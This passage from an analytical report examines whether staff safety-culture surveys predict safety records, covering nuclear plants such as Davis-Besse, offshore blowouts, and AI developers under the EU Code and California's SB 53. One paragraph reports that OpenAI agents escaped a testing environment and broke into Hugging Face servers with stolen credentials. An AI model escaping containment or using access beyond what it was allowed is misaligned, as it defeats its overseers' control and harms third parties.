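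*Assessing safety culture in the energy industry* (2026) reports the same kind of test on a newer version of the questionnaire for the wider energy industry. The three parts again fitted the answers acceptably, and the scores were consistent. These results concern how the questionnaire's statements relate to one another and to other questionnaires, so they don't show whether it predicts events.

The Valencia researchers study behaviour instead of accidents because accidents are rare and unevenly distributed, while behaviour is common and closer to the psychological causes that interest them (Martínez-Córcoles, Gracia Lerín and Peiró Silla, 2018, *Human Safety Performance in High Reliability Organizations*). They divide behaviour into compliance with safety rules, voluntary participation in safety activities, and risky behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe.

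This is a sensible way to study why people work safely, but researchers who stop at behaviour have to assume that safer behaviour leads to fewer events at the plant. The group has also mostly relied on employees' own accounts of their behaviour. A 2011 study by Martínez-Córcoles and colleagues, for example, examined how leadership at one nuclear plant related to the safety behaviour that employees perceived. The study could help the plant train its managers, but a study of one plant can't show whether plants with better leaders have fewer scrams.

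### Three companies with almost the same score

Spain also has a survey of its whole nuclear industry. *Safety Culture in the Spanish Nuclear Power Plants* (Badia, Navajas and Losilla, 2020) analyses answers from 4,326 workers at the three organisations that run the country's seven reactors, collected in independent assessments in 2015, 2018 and 2019. The workers used seven-point scales to rate several subjects, including how important safety is to success and how free they feel to raise concerns.

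| Scale | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Organisation 3 | Standard deviation of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety | 5.94 | 5.91 | 5.86 | 0.77 |
| Freedom to raise concerns | 4.61 | 4.81 | 4.58 | 1.42 |

Based on these averages, differences between organisations account for about 0.1% of the variation in the first scale and 0.6% in the second. In the American survey, differences between sites accounted for about 5.6% of the variation in the overall score. A survey can't predict which organisation will have more events if they all score the same. But the Spanish figures are for whole organisations, some of which have several reactors, so they may not show differences between plants.

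Workers' answers differed much more within organisations than between them. Permanent staff averaged 5.07 on freedom to raise concerns, and contractors averaged 4.47. Contractors were 57% of those who stated their employment status, compared with 7% in the American survey. If one plant's sample was 40% contractors and another's was 60%, the second would score 0.12 lower even if each group held the same opinions at both plants. That is half the gap between the highest and lowest organisations. A comparison of Spanish plants would therefore have to adjust for the share of contractors.

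Where people worked also affected their answers. In smaller samples, 83% of headquarters staff but only 47% of plant staff thought well of how their organisation set goals and distributed money, people and equipment. Executives who rely on what they hear at headquarters may therefore miss a complaint that is common at the plants.

Badia and colleagues aimed to describe the culture, so they did not compare the answers with scrams, inspections or any other outcome. Spain's regulator, a public research centre and the electricity industry agreed on these assessments in 1999, and assessors have used mostly the same method for 20 years. Researchers with access to the older results could therefore compare changes in each plant's scores with its later safety record, which nobody could do with the single American survey.

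### Why Europe has no plant-level test

Most European studies cover too few organisations to test whether plants with higher average scores are safer, however many people they survey. The table gives the correlation each study would need for statistical significance if each plant or organisation counted as one data point.

| Study | Plants or organisations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lee at Sellafield | 1 | None possible |
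| Tomás and colleagues | 2 | None testable |
| Lee and Harrison | 3 | 0.997 |
| Badia and colleagues | 3 | 0.997 |
| Siegl and colleagues | 15 | 0.51 |

The Nordic countries have the same difficulty. In 2005 Teemu Reiman, Pia Oedewald and Carl Rollenhagen used questionnaires and interviews to compare the maintenance units at Olkiluoto in Finland and Forsmark in Sweden. They could describe two different cultures in detail, but they could not test statistically which was safer.

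France is the best place in Europe to test whether survey scores predict safety, because one company, EDF, runs 57 reactors at 18 sites under a single regulator. EDF could compare each site's scores with its later scrams and reported events without having to reconcile different owners or national rules. With 18 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so EDF would need several years of events.

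Confidentiality is a second obstacle. Badia and colleagues had to hide the names of the three Spanish organisations, and the data are not public. With so few organisations, removing the names may not protect them. If a study reported that the lowest-scoring of three companies had five scrams in a year, anyone could identify that company from public records. A company that expects to be identified may refuse to take part or press its staff for more favourable answers. Pooling results from many plants across countries would make each plant harder to identify.

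Pooling data from different countries can also mislead, because countries have different rules about which events plants must report. For example, two plants in one country might score 5.4 and 5.6 and report four and three events. In a second country, where plants must report smaller events, two plants might score 5.8 and 6.0 and report eight and seven. In both countries the plant with the higher score has fewer events, yet the correlation between score and events across all four plants is +0.76. An analyst who ignored the difference in reporting rules could wrongly conclude that a better safety culture makes plants less safe.

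The scores may not be comparable either. The British survey uses a five-point scale and the Spanish one a seven-point scale, and their statements differ. Even if the statements were the same, translating one can make it milder, and people in some countries may be more willing to choose "strongly agree".

Analysts can remove many of these differences by subtracting each country's average from its plants' scores and event counts, so that they compare plants only with others in the same country. Countries with a single plant, such as Hungary, Slovenia and the Netherlands, would then add nothing to the result. Scrams would be the easiest outcome to start with, because the World Association of Nuclear Operators already collects scram rates using a common definition.

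However, a joint study could not be much larger than the American one. Even including Russia and Ukraine, Europe has only about 60 nuclear power sites, compared with 63 in the 2010 survey. European researchers would learn more by repeating the survey at the same plants and following them for several years.

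## Using a survey score to pick out a troubled plant

A company or regulator that uses a culture survey as a warning has to decide whether one plant's score is low enough to act on. The industry-wide correlation between survey scores and plant safety is only a weak guide to that decision.

### How many flags are false

Suppose that the true correlation between survey scores and later performance is 0.3 (ignoring the sign), that both are normally distributed, and that a regulator flags the quarter of plants with the lowest scores. With 63 sites, the regulator would flag 16. If scores were unrelated to performance, four of the 16 (25%) would be in the worst quarter for performance. With a correlation of 0.3, about six (38%) would be. The other ten or so flags would be false alarms, and the regulator would miss about ten of the 16 worst performers.

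| True correlation | Flagged sites that are in the worst quarter | False alarms among 16 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 38% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 8 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 6 |

A good score is even less informative than a bad one. At a correlation of 0.3, about 21% of the sites scoring above the lowest quarter on the survey would be in the worst quarter for safety, compared with 25% of all sites. Such a score therefore gives a manager little reason to worry less about a plant.

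Flagging fewer plants makes each flag more reliable but misses more troubled plants. If the regulator flagged only the three lowest-scoring sites (5%), nearly half the flags would be correct, but it would find only one or two of the 16 worst performers. False alarms also become more common when the trouble is rarer. If the regulator flagged 16 sites to find the worst three, only one or two of the flags would be correct. An even smaller share would be correct for serious accidents, which are far rarer.

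Some of these false alarms would be badly run plants that had a lucky year. Others would come from noise in the survey. If a second random sample of staff took the survey, and it was as reliable as the 2010 site scores, only about 62% of the flagged sites would score in the lowest quarter again.

### No agreed pass mark

Nobody has established a score below which a plant is unsafe. One reason is that performance in the 2010 results seems to worsen gradually as scores fall, with no sharp boundary. Accidents are also too rare to show where a boundary should be, and scores from questionnaires with different statements can't be compared. Even with perfect data, the right cut-off would depend on what happens to a flagged plant. A cut-off that flags many plants makes sense if each one gets a week of interviews, but not if each one is shut down.

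FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, faced this problem after severe corrosion was discovered there in 2002. It set numerical goals for restarting the reactor, such as fewer than 500 jobs in the maintenance backlog and an individual error rate of 0.50 per 10,000 hours worked. But FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002) set only "an improving trend" as the goal for the staff's freedom to raise concerns.

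In August 2002, 72% of those surveyed at Davis-Besse said they could raise nuclear or quality concerns without fear of retaliation. *Chillin’ at the NRC*, a later article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that only 61% of the workforce at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the plant's regulator, felt they could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that the NRC had the worse climate. But a 70% pass mark would have cleared Davis-Besse and not the NRC, and anyone proposing one would have to explain that result.

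### What a survey adds to existing indicators

Regulators already have scram counts, inspection findings and allegations. Incremental validity is the improvement in a prediction when an analyst adds a new measure to the information already available. If the existing indicators correlate at r₁ with later performance, the survey correlates at r₂ with it, and the two correlate with each other at r₁₂, together they account for this share of the variance:

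R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

For example, suppose r₁ is 0.5 and the other two correlations are 0.3, again ignoring signs. The existing indicators alone explain 25% of the variance, and adding the survey raises this to 27.5%. If the regulator flagged 16 sites every year, using the survey would add about one correct flag every five years.

If a survey measured something entirely different from the existing indicators (r₁₂ = 0), R² would rise to 34%, which would produce about three more correct flags every four years. A survey is therefore most useful when it detects problems that haven't yet affected a plant's record. The 2010 study didn't test this. Estimates from its published correlations suggest that the survey might have added something to the previous year's record in predicting allegations and the chemistry index, but perhaps nothing in predicting scrams.

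### Davis-Besse before and after the corrosion

In March 2002 FENOC discovered that leaks from cracked tubing had extensively corroded the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), GAO, Congress's auditor, called it the most serious safety issue facing the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

Staff had answered surveys in 1999 and in January 2002, weeks before the discovery. FENOC compared the results with those of a third survey in August 2002. The table gives the percentage of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with some of the paraphrased statements.

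| Statement | 1999 | January 2002 | August 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can challenge a non-conservative decision by management | 48% | 81% | 70% |
| I can raise concerns without fear of retaliation | 73% | 89% | 72% |
| Management is willing to listen to problems | 47% | 72% | 63% |
| The corrective action programme identifies potential safety issues | 41% | 82% | 57% |
| The corrective action programme deals with root causes | 45% | 75% | 45% |
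| Average of all 13 statements with three results | 58% | 80% | 62% |

The scores rose steeply before the discovery and fell after it. INPO advises plants to watch the trend, which would have been reassuring in January 2002, although the corrosion must already have been well advanced. Three-quarters of staff agreed with the last statement in the table, that the corrective action programme (the plant's system for recording and fixing problems) dealt with root causes. FENOC's investigators later concluded that it had been addressing symptoms instead.

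Some of the rise may have been real. Staff filed 3,478 problem reports in 2001, up from 2,308 in 1999, which fits with growing confidence that managers would listen, although people can report only what they recognise as a problem. The mix of respondents may also have changed. FENOC didn't report how many people answered the first two surveys, and the third, with roughly 380 respondents, included contractors.

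The number of allegations was not an early warning either. The NRC received three about the plant in 1999, none in 2000 and two in 2001, then 25 in the first eight months of 2002. Both measures got worse only after the corrosion was known.

FENOC then hired Performance, Safety, and Health Associates to carry out an outside evaluation, *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). In February 2003, 661 of the plant's 830 permanent staff completed a questionnaire, and their overall score for "attention to safety" was high. The consultants also held 88 interviews and observed more than 50 meetings and work activities. They concluded that the five characteristics of a good safety culture were "not yet clearly evident" at the plant.

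The consultants saw in meetings that junior staff seldom volunteered information or challenged assumptions when senior managers were present, and that people talked more freely without them. An average score could not have shown this. The questionnaire was useful too, because it showed that managers had a higher opinion than their staff of how much the plant valued safety. The consultants wrote that they didn't usually find this gap at other nuclear plants, although Miller and colleagues found that managers nearly everywhere give higher ratings than their staff.

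This comparison of questionnaires and interviews is unfair because the consultants knew about the corrosion before they arrived. They might have judged the same meetings more generously at a plant with a clean record.

### Two offshore blowouts

Crews on two offshore installations also answered surveys before a blowout, which is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well. In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian platform, with two investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004. The survey gave a much more favourable picture of the platform than the investigations did.

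Gas from the blowout surrounded the platform and could easily have caused a disaster, but it didn't ignite. Most of the crew left by helicopter. According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), about 35 people stayed behind and broke several safety regulations by restoring main power so that they could pump drilling mud into the well. Breaking the rules helped them eventually stop the flow, although culture surveys commonly treat following procedures as a sign of good safety. Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame the conditions that led to the blowout on a culture of optimising business performance.

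A survey on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had a more mixed result. In March 2010, about five weeks before the blowout that killed 11 people, reviewers surveyed and interviewed the crew for the rig's owner, Transocean. The reviewers judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. But 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

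Readers can cite the 46% as evidence that surveys work, or the favourable overall judgement as evidence that they fail. Almost any long questionnaire produces a few bad results, and these look like warnings after an accident. A fair test would need a rule, written before the accident, for which results count as a warning.

We can't calculate an error rate from these three cases, since people study them only because something went wrong. We would also need to know how many plants and rigs without accidents had poor scores and how many had good ones. For example, if 46% is a typical figure for drilling rigs, it wasn't a warning sign.

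Even three clear failures would prove little. A survey with a true correlation of 0.3 misses 62% of the worst quarter of plants, so it would miss all three about 24% of the time, compared with 42% for a useless survey. The cases do show that a reassuring survey can come shortly before a very serious event.

### When scores have consequences

The 2010 correlations come from a survey in which a low score carried no penalty. Ken Koves of INPO told the NRC's advisory committee that staff would have seen it as research, separate from INPO's plant evaluations. If a low score could delay a restart or cost a manager a bonus, people would have reasons to change the answers, and the correlation might weaken or disappear.

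Respondents wouldn't have to change their answers much to improve a plant's standing. If a quarter of them ticked "agree" instead of "somewhat agree", the plant's score would rise by 0.25 points. With differences between sites as small as those in 2010, that would move a typical plant in the lowest quarter to about the industry average.

Managers can coach staff without being dishonest. A manager might hold a meeting about the importance of a questioning attitude the week before the survey, and staff would then recognise the approved answers. Dennis Bley, who chaired the meeting at which Koves spoke, raised this worry when he asked about respondents who already knew INPO's principles. Coaching would do the most harm if managers at the plants with the worst problems did the most of it.

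Managers may also put pressure on staff. In a department of six people, it is easy to guess who gave the poor ratings, and a manager who demands an explanation teaches them to answer differently next time. A company can also raise its average score by improving what is already good without fixing its worst problem.

Davis-Besse's managers had a direct interest in their own ratings, since they had to meet the standard they set. Before restart, managers from 21 departments graded the plant's safety culture by colour and combined the grades. When inspectors asked how the grades were combined, the company produced a system of simple averages. The NRC (2004) objected that averaging could hide a serious weakness among minor ones and lead to an inappropriate recommendation to restart. It also questioned several criteria for Yellow, a grade that still allowed the plant to restart. The company replaced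 the averages with written judgements and revised many criteria. The inspectors didn't accuse anyone of manipulation.

In August 2004 the NRC's commissioners decided how inspectors should assess culture at all plants. NRC's *Safety Culture Initiative Summary Results* (2005) quotes their instruction that staff "should not use surveys of licensee personnel" (employees of the companies licensed to run plants). The commissioners told staff to rely instead on inspectors' observations and other indicators the agency already had, and to develop tools for more objective findings.

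The instruction keeps the NRC from relying on answers that a plant could coach its workers to give. But observations and existing indicators had also failed to identify the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so the commissioners were choosing between two imperfect sources of information. Surveys still play a part in regulation, because the NRC reviews the plants' own culture assessments, many of which include one.

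### A low score as a reason to ask questions

False alarms matter less if a low score leads only to a plant visit. At a correlation of 0.3, assessors who investigate the lowest-scoring quarter would visit about 2.6 plants for each one they find in the worst quarter for performance, compared with four if they chose plants at random. That reduction is worthwhile, provided they don't treat the remaining plants as safe.

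Davis-Besse used a survey this way before it restarted. In November 2003, staff in several important departments gave more negative answers than they had in March. The NRC kept an item on its restart checklist open until it understood why. FENOC hired a team to hold group interviews in the affected departments, and the NRC then interviewed a random 25% of staff in operations, plant engineering, maintenance and quality assurance.

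The NRC (2004) reported that the most common complaint was fatigue. People had been working long hours and compulsory overtime since the shutdown in 2002, and some had found ways of coping that their managers didn't know about. Staff also described schedule pressure and remarks by managers that they found intimidating. Some saw a reorganisation of the operating crews as retaliation.

The survey had shown which departments were unhappy, and the interviews gave managers specific problems to fix. FENOC's team had said the main complaint was about working hours. The NRC pointed out that shorter hours might not be enough to deal with fatigue. It found no performance deficiencies resulting from the decline and closed the checklist item. Nobody can tell whether the follow-up prevented an event or the low scores were a false alarm.

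Other assessors have argued for combining methods. In *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012), a consultant describes differences between questionnaire and interview results at Norway's national rail administration and concludes that questionnaires alone aren't enough. Consultants who sell interviews have an interest in that conclusion, but the Davis-Besse case supports it. In *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, Carroll treats surveys as opportunities for inquiry and suggests that managers could use them for regular discussion as well as when problems arise.

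When the NRC itself assesses the culture of a troubled plant, it doesn't use a questionnaire. Its procedure (NRC, 2019) requires assessors to examine each trait with at least two methods, such as interviews and observation of work. They disregard low morale unless it contributes significantly to a weakness in safety culture, a distinction a survey average can't make. They also have to check how the plant ran its own survey, including whether supervisors stayed in the room and how staff think managers used the results.

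Follow-up findings don't automatically lead to repairs. At Davis-Besse, the company didn't enter the results of the November 2003 surveys into its corrective action programme until NRC inspectors raised the matter in December.

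## Validating culture surveys at AI developers

Nuclear operators try to provide evidence that their staff take safety seriously, and regulators and researchers have begun asking AI developers to do the same. No published study appears to have compared staff survey scores at AI developers with later events. Any advice on validating such a survey is therefore an inference from nuclear power and other industries.

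### Who wants culture measured

The most specific request comes from the European Union. Companies that sell general-purpose AI models can voluntarily sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. In Measure 8.3 of that chapter, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". One of the measure's seven example indicators is that anonymous surveys show staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), know the channels for doing so, and can understand the company's safety framework.

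Measure 8.3 gives a staff survey as an example but doesn't require one. It sets no questionnaire, response rate or pass mark, and it doesn't require companies to compare survey answers with incidents.

Researchers have mostly asked for audits of AI developers' safety culture. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which takes its definition of safety culture from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that researchers want these audits to become common practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should check not only whether safety policies exist, but also whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses ("latent pathogens") and situations that invite mistakes ("error traps") before they cause an incident. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on healthy risk culture in an example safety framework.

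*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that AI governance researchers see a strong safety culture as one of the main lessons of nuclear regulation. It describes their work on domestic regulation as "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven methods. Many nuclear methods have a long record, but only one published study has tested the culture survey across a large number of sites.

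### What anyone has measured

The closest thing to a published culture score comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rated nine developers on 37 indicators. One of these, "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", covers whether employees feel safe reporting safety concerns. The institute did not survey employees. It gave outside experts evidence about leaders' behaviour and past incidents, along with replies to a company questionnaire, which five of the nine developers returned. The experts graded whole domains, so culture has no grade of its own. The institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

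The reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. They found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and disagreed about what to conclude from that. Low counts of allegations at nuclear plants are similarly ambiguous.

Other ratings cover documents only. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, including some on risk culture. The median score was 18%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues caution that written commitments may not reflect what a company does. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, rated how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* states that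 the rating does not cover culture or past retaliation.

Two surveys have gone to AI workers. AIWI developed one of them with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. The survey is anonymous, and respondents don't have to name their employer. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare companies. The results could show how common certain fears are, but nobody will be able to match them with incidents at a particular company.

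The other survey, by Movchan Agency, found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. The 82% also includes anyone who stayed silent even once, so it could be high even if workers nearly always speak up. For example, if every worker had 33 concerns and a 5% chance of staying silent about each, about 82% would have stayed silent at least once and 50% more than once, which is close to the reported result.

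### Too few companies to compare

The obvious way to validate a survey is to copy the nuclear study and correlate each company's average score with its later safety record, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers' governance documents with the EU Code. With eight companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be statistically significant. In the nuclear study, the strongest of the 22 correlations between overall survey score and plant performance was 0.45.

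| Companies | Correlation needed for significance | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0.40 | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | -0.61 to 0.91 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.71 | -0.42 to 0.86 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.67 | -0.36 to 0.84 | 9% |
| 12 | 0.58 | -0.23 to 0.79 | 12% |
| 63 (the nuclear sites) | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.59 | 50% |

An observed correlation of 0.40 would be good by the standards of this field, but with only eight companies it would be compatible with a very strong relationship, no relationship, or one in the opposite direction. Surveying more employees at each company would hardly change this.

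Repeating the survey every year helps less than one might expect, because a company tends to resemble itself from one year to the next. If both scores and outcomes correlate at 0.8 between any two years, five annual rounds at eight companies contain about as much information as one round at 11 companies:

effective number = (8 × 5) / (1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 11

Even a significant correlation between companies may mean little. The *AI Safety Index* grades governance, the domain that includes reporting culture, separately from current harms. If we convert the letter grades to numbers, the two domains correlate at 0.77 across the nine companies, well above the threshold for significance. But the graders for both domains came from the same panel, and they can find more to credit in both when a company publishes more about itself.

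Comparing companies therefore can't validate a culture survey, but comparing teams within companies might, because a large developer has dozens of teams. Such a study needs an outcome recorded for each team.

### What could stand in for safety

Researchers at AI companies would need outcome measures to replace scrams and inspection findings. The table lists four candidates. The assessments in its last column are inferences, because nobody has tested these outcomes against a survey.

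| Outcome | Who records it | How opinion or disclosure could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safety incidents | The developer, which passes serious ones to regulators | Staff who feel safe report more |
| Missed commitments in safety policies | Outside groups, mostly from public documents | Companies choose what to disclose and can rewrite the policy |
| Time to fix known faults | The developer's engineers, in internal tracking systems | Staff choose what to log and when to call it fixed |
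| Outside evaluators' findings | Evaluators such as METR | Findings depend on access and on how freely staff talk |

Incident counts are probably the worst measure for validating a culture survey, though they are the most tempting. They depend on how many faults a team reports as well as how many it has. Suppose a team with a good culture has 10 faults in a year and reports 80% of them, while a team with a poor culture has 15 and reports 40%. The records would show eight faults for the first team and six for the second, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that a good culture makes AI less safe.

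A company could get around this by planting harmless faults in a team's work and measuring what share the team reports. If the second team reported 40% of the planted faults, the company could estimate that the team's six reports of real faults came from a total of about 15. The company would have to plant several dozen faults across similar teams to get a usable estimate, and planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

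Incident counts also need a denominator, because a developer that runs ten times as many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) will probably have more incidents even if its staff are equally careful. The NRC counts scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, but there is no obvious equivalent for a company whose models do millions of different jobs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a recommendation that developers decide in advance which events are reportable, which would help make the counts consistent.

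Staff opinion hardly affects a count of missed commitments, but many commitments are vaguely worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, which makes it hard to establish that a company broke its word. Companies can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. To account for such changes, an analyst could save each policy on the day of the survey and judge the company's later conduct against that version. The main drawback is that most commitments apply to the whole company, so there are again only eight or nine cases.

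The time a team takes to fix known faults looks like the best outcome for a first study. Teams have many faults, their records already include dates, and slow repairs are a plausible sign that a team is putting other goals ahead of safety. But the analyst has to count faults that are still open. If a team fixes eight serious faults in ten days each and leaves four open for 200 days, its average for completed repairs is only ten days. A better measure is the share of serious faults fixed within 30 days, which is 67% for this team. Someone outside the team should rate how serious each fault is and check a sample of the repairs.

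Evaluators' findings have the great advantage of coming from outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to the Associated Press story by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

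An investigation like this can explain one event in depth, but the number of findings is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that invites investigators will have more findings against it than one that doesn't. The Future of Life Institute also found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some outside testers depend on payment from the developer. Findings would be more comparable if evaluators ran the same tests on a fixed schedule at every company.

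### What the new laws will record

Incident-reporting laws will produce more data from 2027, though little of it in a form that outsiders can compare with surveys. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a system for reporting "critical safety incidents", according to the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53*. Each report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text of the law published by CounselStack.

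The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An analysis for the California Legislature says it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Correlating survey scores with incidents requires both figures for each company, so the published totals will be useless for validation. The individual reports would be more useful, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the public might not have access to them.

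The incident counts will probably be small as well. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is like recording accidents at nuclear plants but leaving out many of the precursors.

California will also gain a rough counterpart to the NRC's allegation counts. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries will be at least as hard to interpret as the NRC's counts. The final law protects employees but not contractors, so contractors may stay silent only because they are unprotected. LawAI notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain kinds of harm, above fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damages. An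 employee's concern about sloppy testing may therefore not clearly qualify.

The EU Code requires more detailed reports. Signatories must identify the model involved, describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and include patterns connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. Their first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, so it could hold the best record of incidents by company. But signatories need not report a near miss that never leads to a serious incident, and there are still far too few signatories to correlate survey scores with incidents.

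Neither system identifies the team responsible. A study of teams would have to rely mainly on the companies' own records.

### Candour after the OpenAI dismissals

A survey works only if people answer honestly, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 gave staff at AI companies a reason to think about the risks of doing so. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan reports both the company's account and the researchers' own.

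The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

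OpenAI gave no further details, and these statements alone don't settle which account is right. For a survey, what colleagues believe about the dismissals matters more than the actual reason for them. An employee who isn't sure which candid remarks would breach policy may choose "agree" to be safe.

After such a dispute, survey scores might fall because people feel less free to speak, or stay high because the most worried employees give safe answers or don't reply. Scores can also rise because critics have left. For example, if three people in a team of ten rate the company at 3 out of 7 and the other seven rate it at 6, the average is 5.1. If the three critics leave, the average rises to 6.0 even though nobody has changed their mind. Companies should therefore survey people who leave, and calculate changes using only teams whose membership has stayed much the same.

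Running the survey outside the company should help, but anonymity makes it harder to know who is answering. AIWI plans to detect impostors by asking questions that only insiders could answer and by monitoring data on how people complete the form. On the page describing these plans, it also promises "no metadata collection". The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee might not assume so.

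Randomised response is an older technique that protects people even if someone sees their answers. Each respondent privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual. If 60% of 400 people say yes when asked whether they have hidden a safety concern, the estimated true share is 20%, because about half the respondents said yes automatically and a fifth of the rest did so truthfully. The coin flips widen the margin of error to about 10 percentage points, which is acceptable for a whole company, but the method is useless for a team of ten.

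### A study of teams with masked data

AI developers could adapt a 2010 arrangement from the nuclear sector, in which Idaho National Laboratory worked with data from INPO and the NRC with the site names masked. No AI developer appears to have proposed this.

Each company would give its teams random codes. An outside survey firm would collect answers under those codes, and the company would send its records of faults and repairs, under the same codes, to a university or government laboratory. Only the laboratory would see both sets of data. It would publish results for all the companies combined, because with eight companies a single well-known incident could identify a company. An evaluator such as METR could supply findings, but it should not match the two sets of data, because it would know the survey scores when it judged the teams.

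The analysis would subtract each company's average from its teams' scores and outcomes, so that it compared teams under the same senior leaders and disclosure rules. Comparing each team with its own past would be better still, because a group that trains models will have different faults from a group that builds a phone app. That comparison is the main reason to repeat the survey, perhaps every six months. Each survey would have to come before the repairs it is supposed to predict, and the analysis would have to control for the team's earlier record.

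The number of teams depends on how noisy the measurements are. Suppose ten people answer in each team and 12% of the variation in answers lies between teams, which is typical of research on organisational climate. The team scores then have a reliability of 0.58. If the repair record has a reliability of 0.50 and the true correlation is 0.40, the expected observed correlation is:

0.40 × √(0.58 × 0.50) ≈ 0.21

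The study would need about 175 teams, or 22 at each of eight companies, to have an 80% chance of detecting this. With 20 respondents per team, about 140 teams would be enough. Together, a few large developers could probably supply this many teams. If the true correlation is only 0.25, however, the study would need about 450 teams of ten, so a first attempt could easily miss a real but modest relationship.

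The nuclear surveys suggest that the questionnaire should ask what happens in the team, such as whether people delay a launch when a test fails, and that any statement about "leadership" should specify which leaders.

The companies could easily avoid two weaknesses of the 2010 study by registering the outcomes before collecting any answers and committing to several rounds at the start. They should also give the laboratory the right to publish a negative result. Frequent reorganisations are a harder problem, because a team that lasts six months provides only one round of data.

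Success would show only that the questionnaire detects differences in how teams deal with faults. A company could use the questionnaire to decide which team to visit first, but the result would not show that the developer with the highest average score is the safest. A few executives make the decisions that worry outsiders most, such as whether to release a dangerous model. Those decisions affect every team at once, so a comparison of teams cannot test them.

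### Surveys before validation

Such a study would take years, and companies have to decide in the meantime whether to survey their staff. Some questions are worth asking without validation, because the answers are what the company wants to know. If 40% of staff can't say how to report a safety concern, the company should tell them, whether or not this correlates with incidents. Two of the three topics in the EU Code's example survey, awareness of reporting channels and understanding of the framework, are of this kind.

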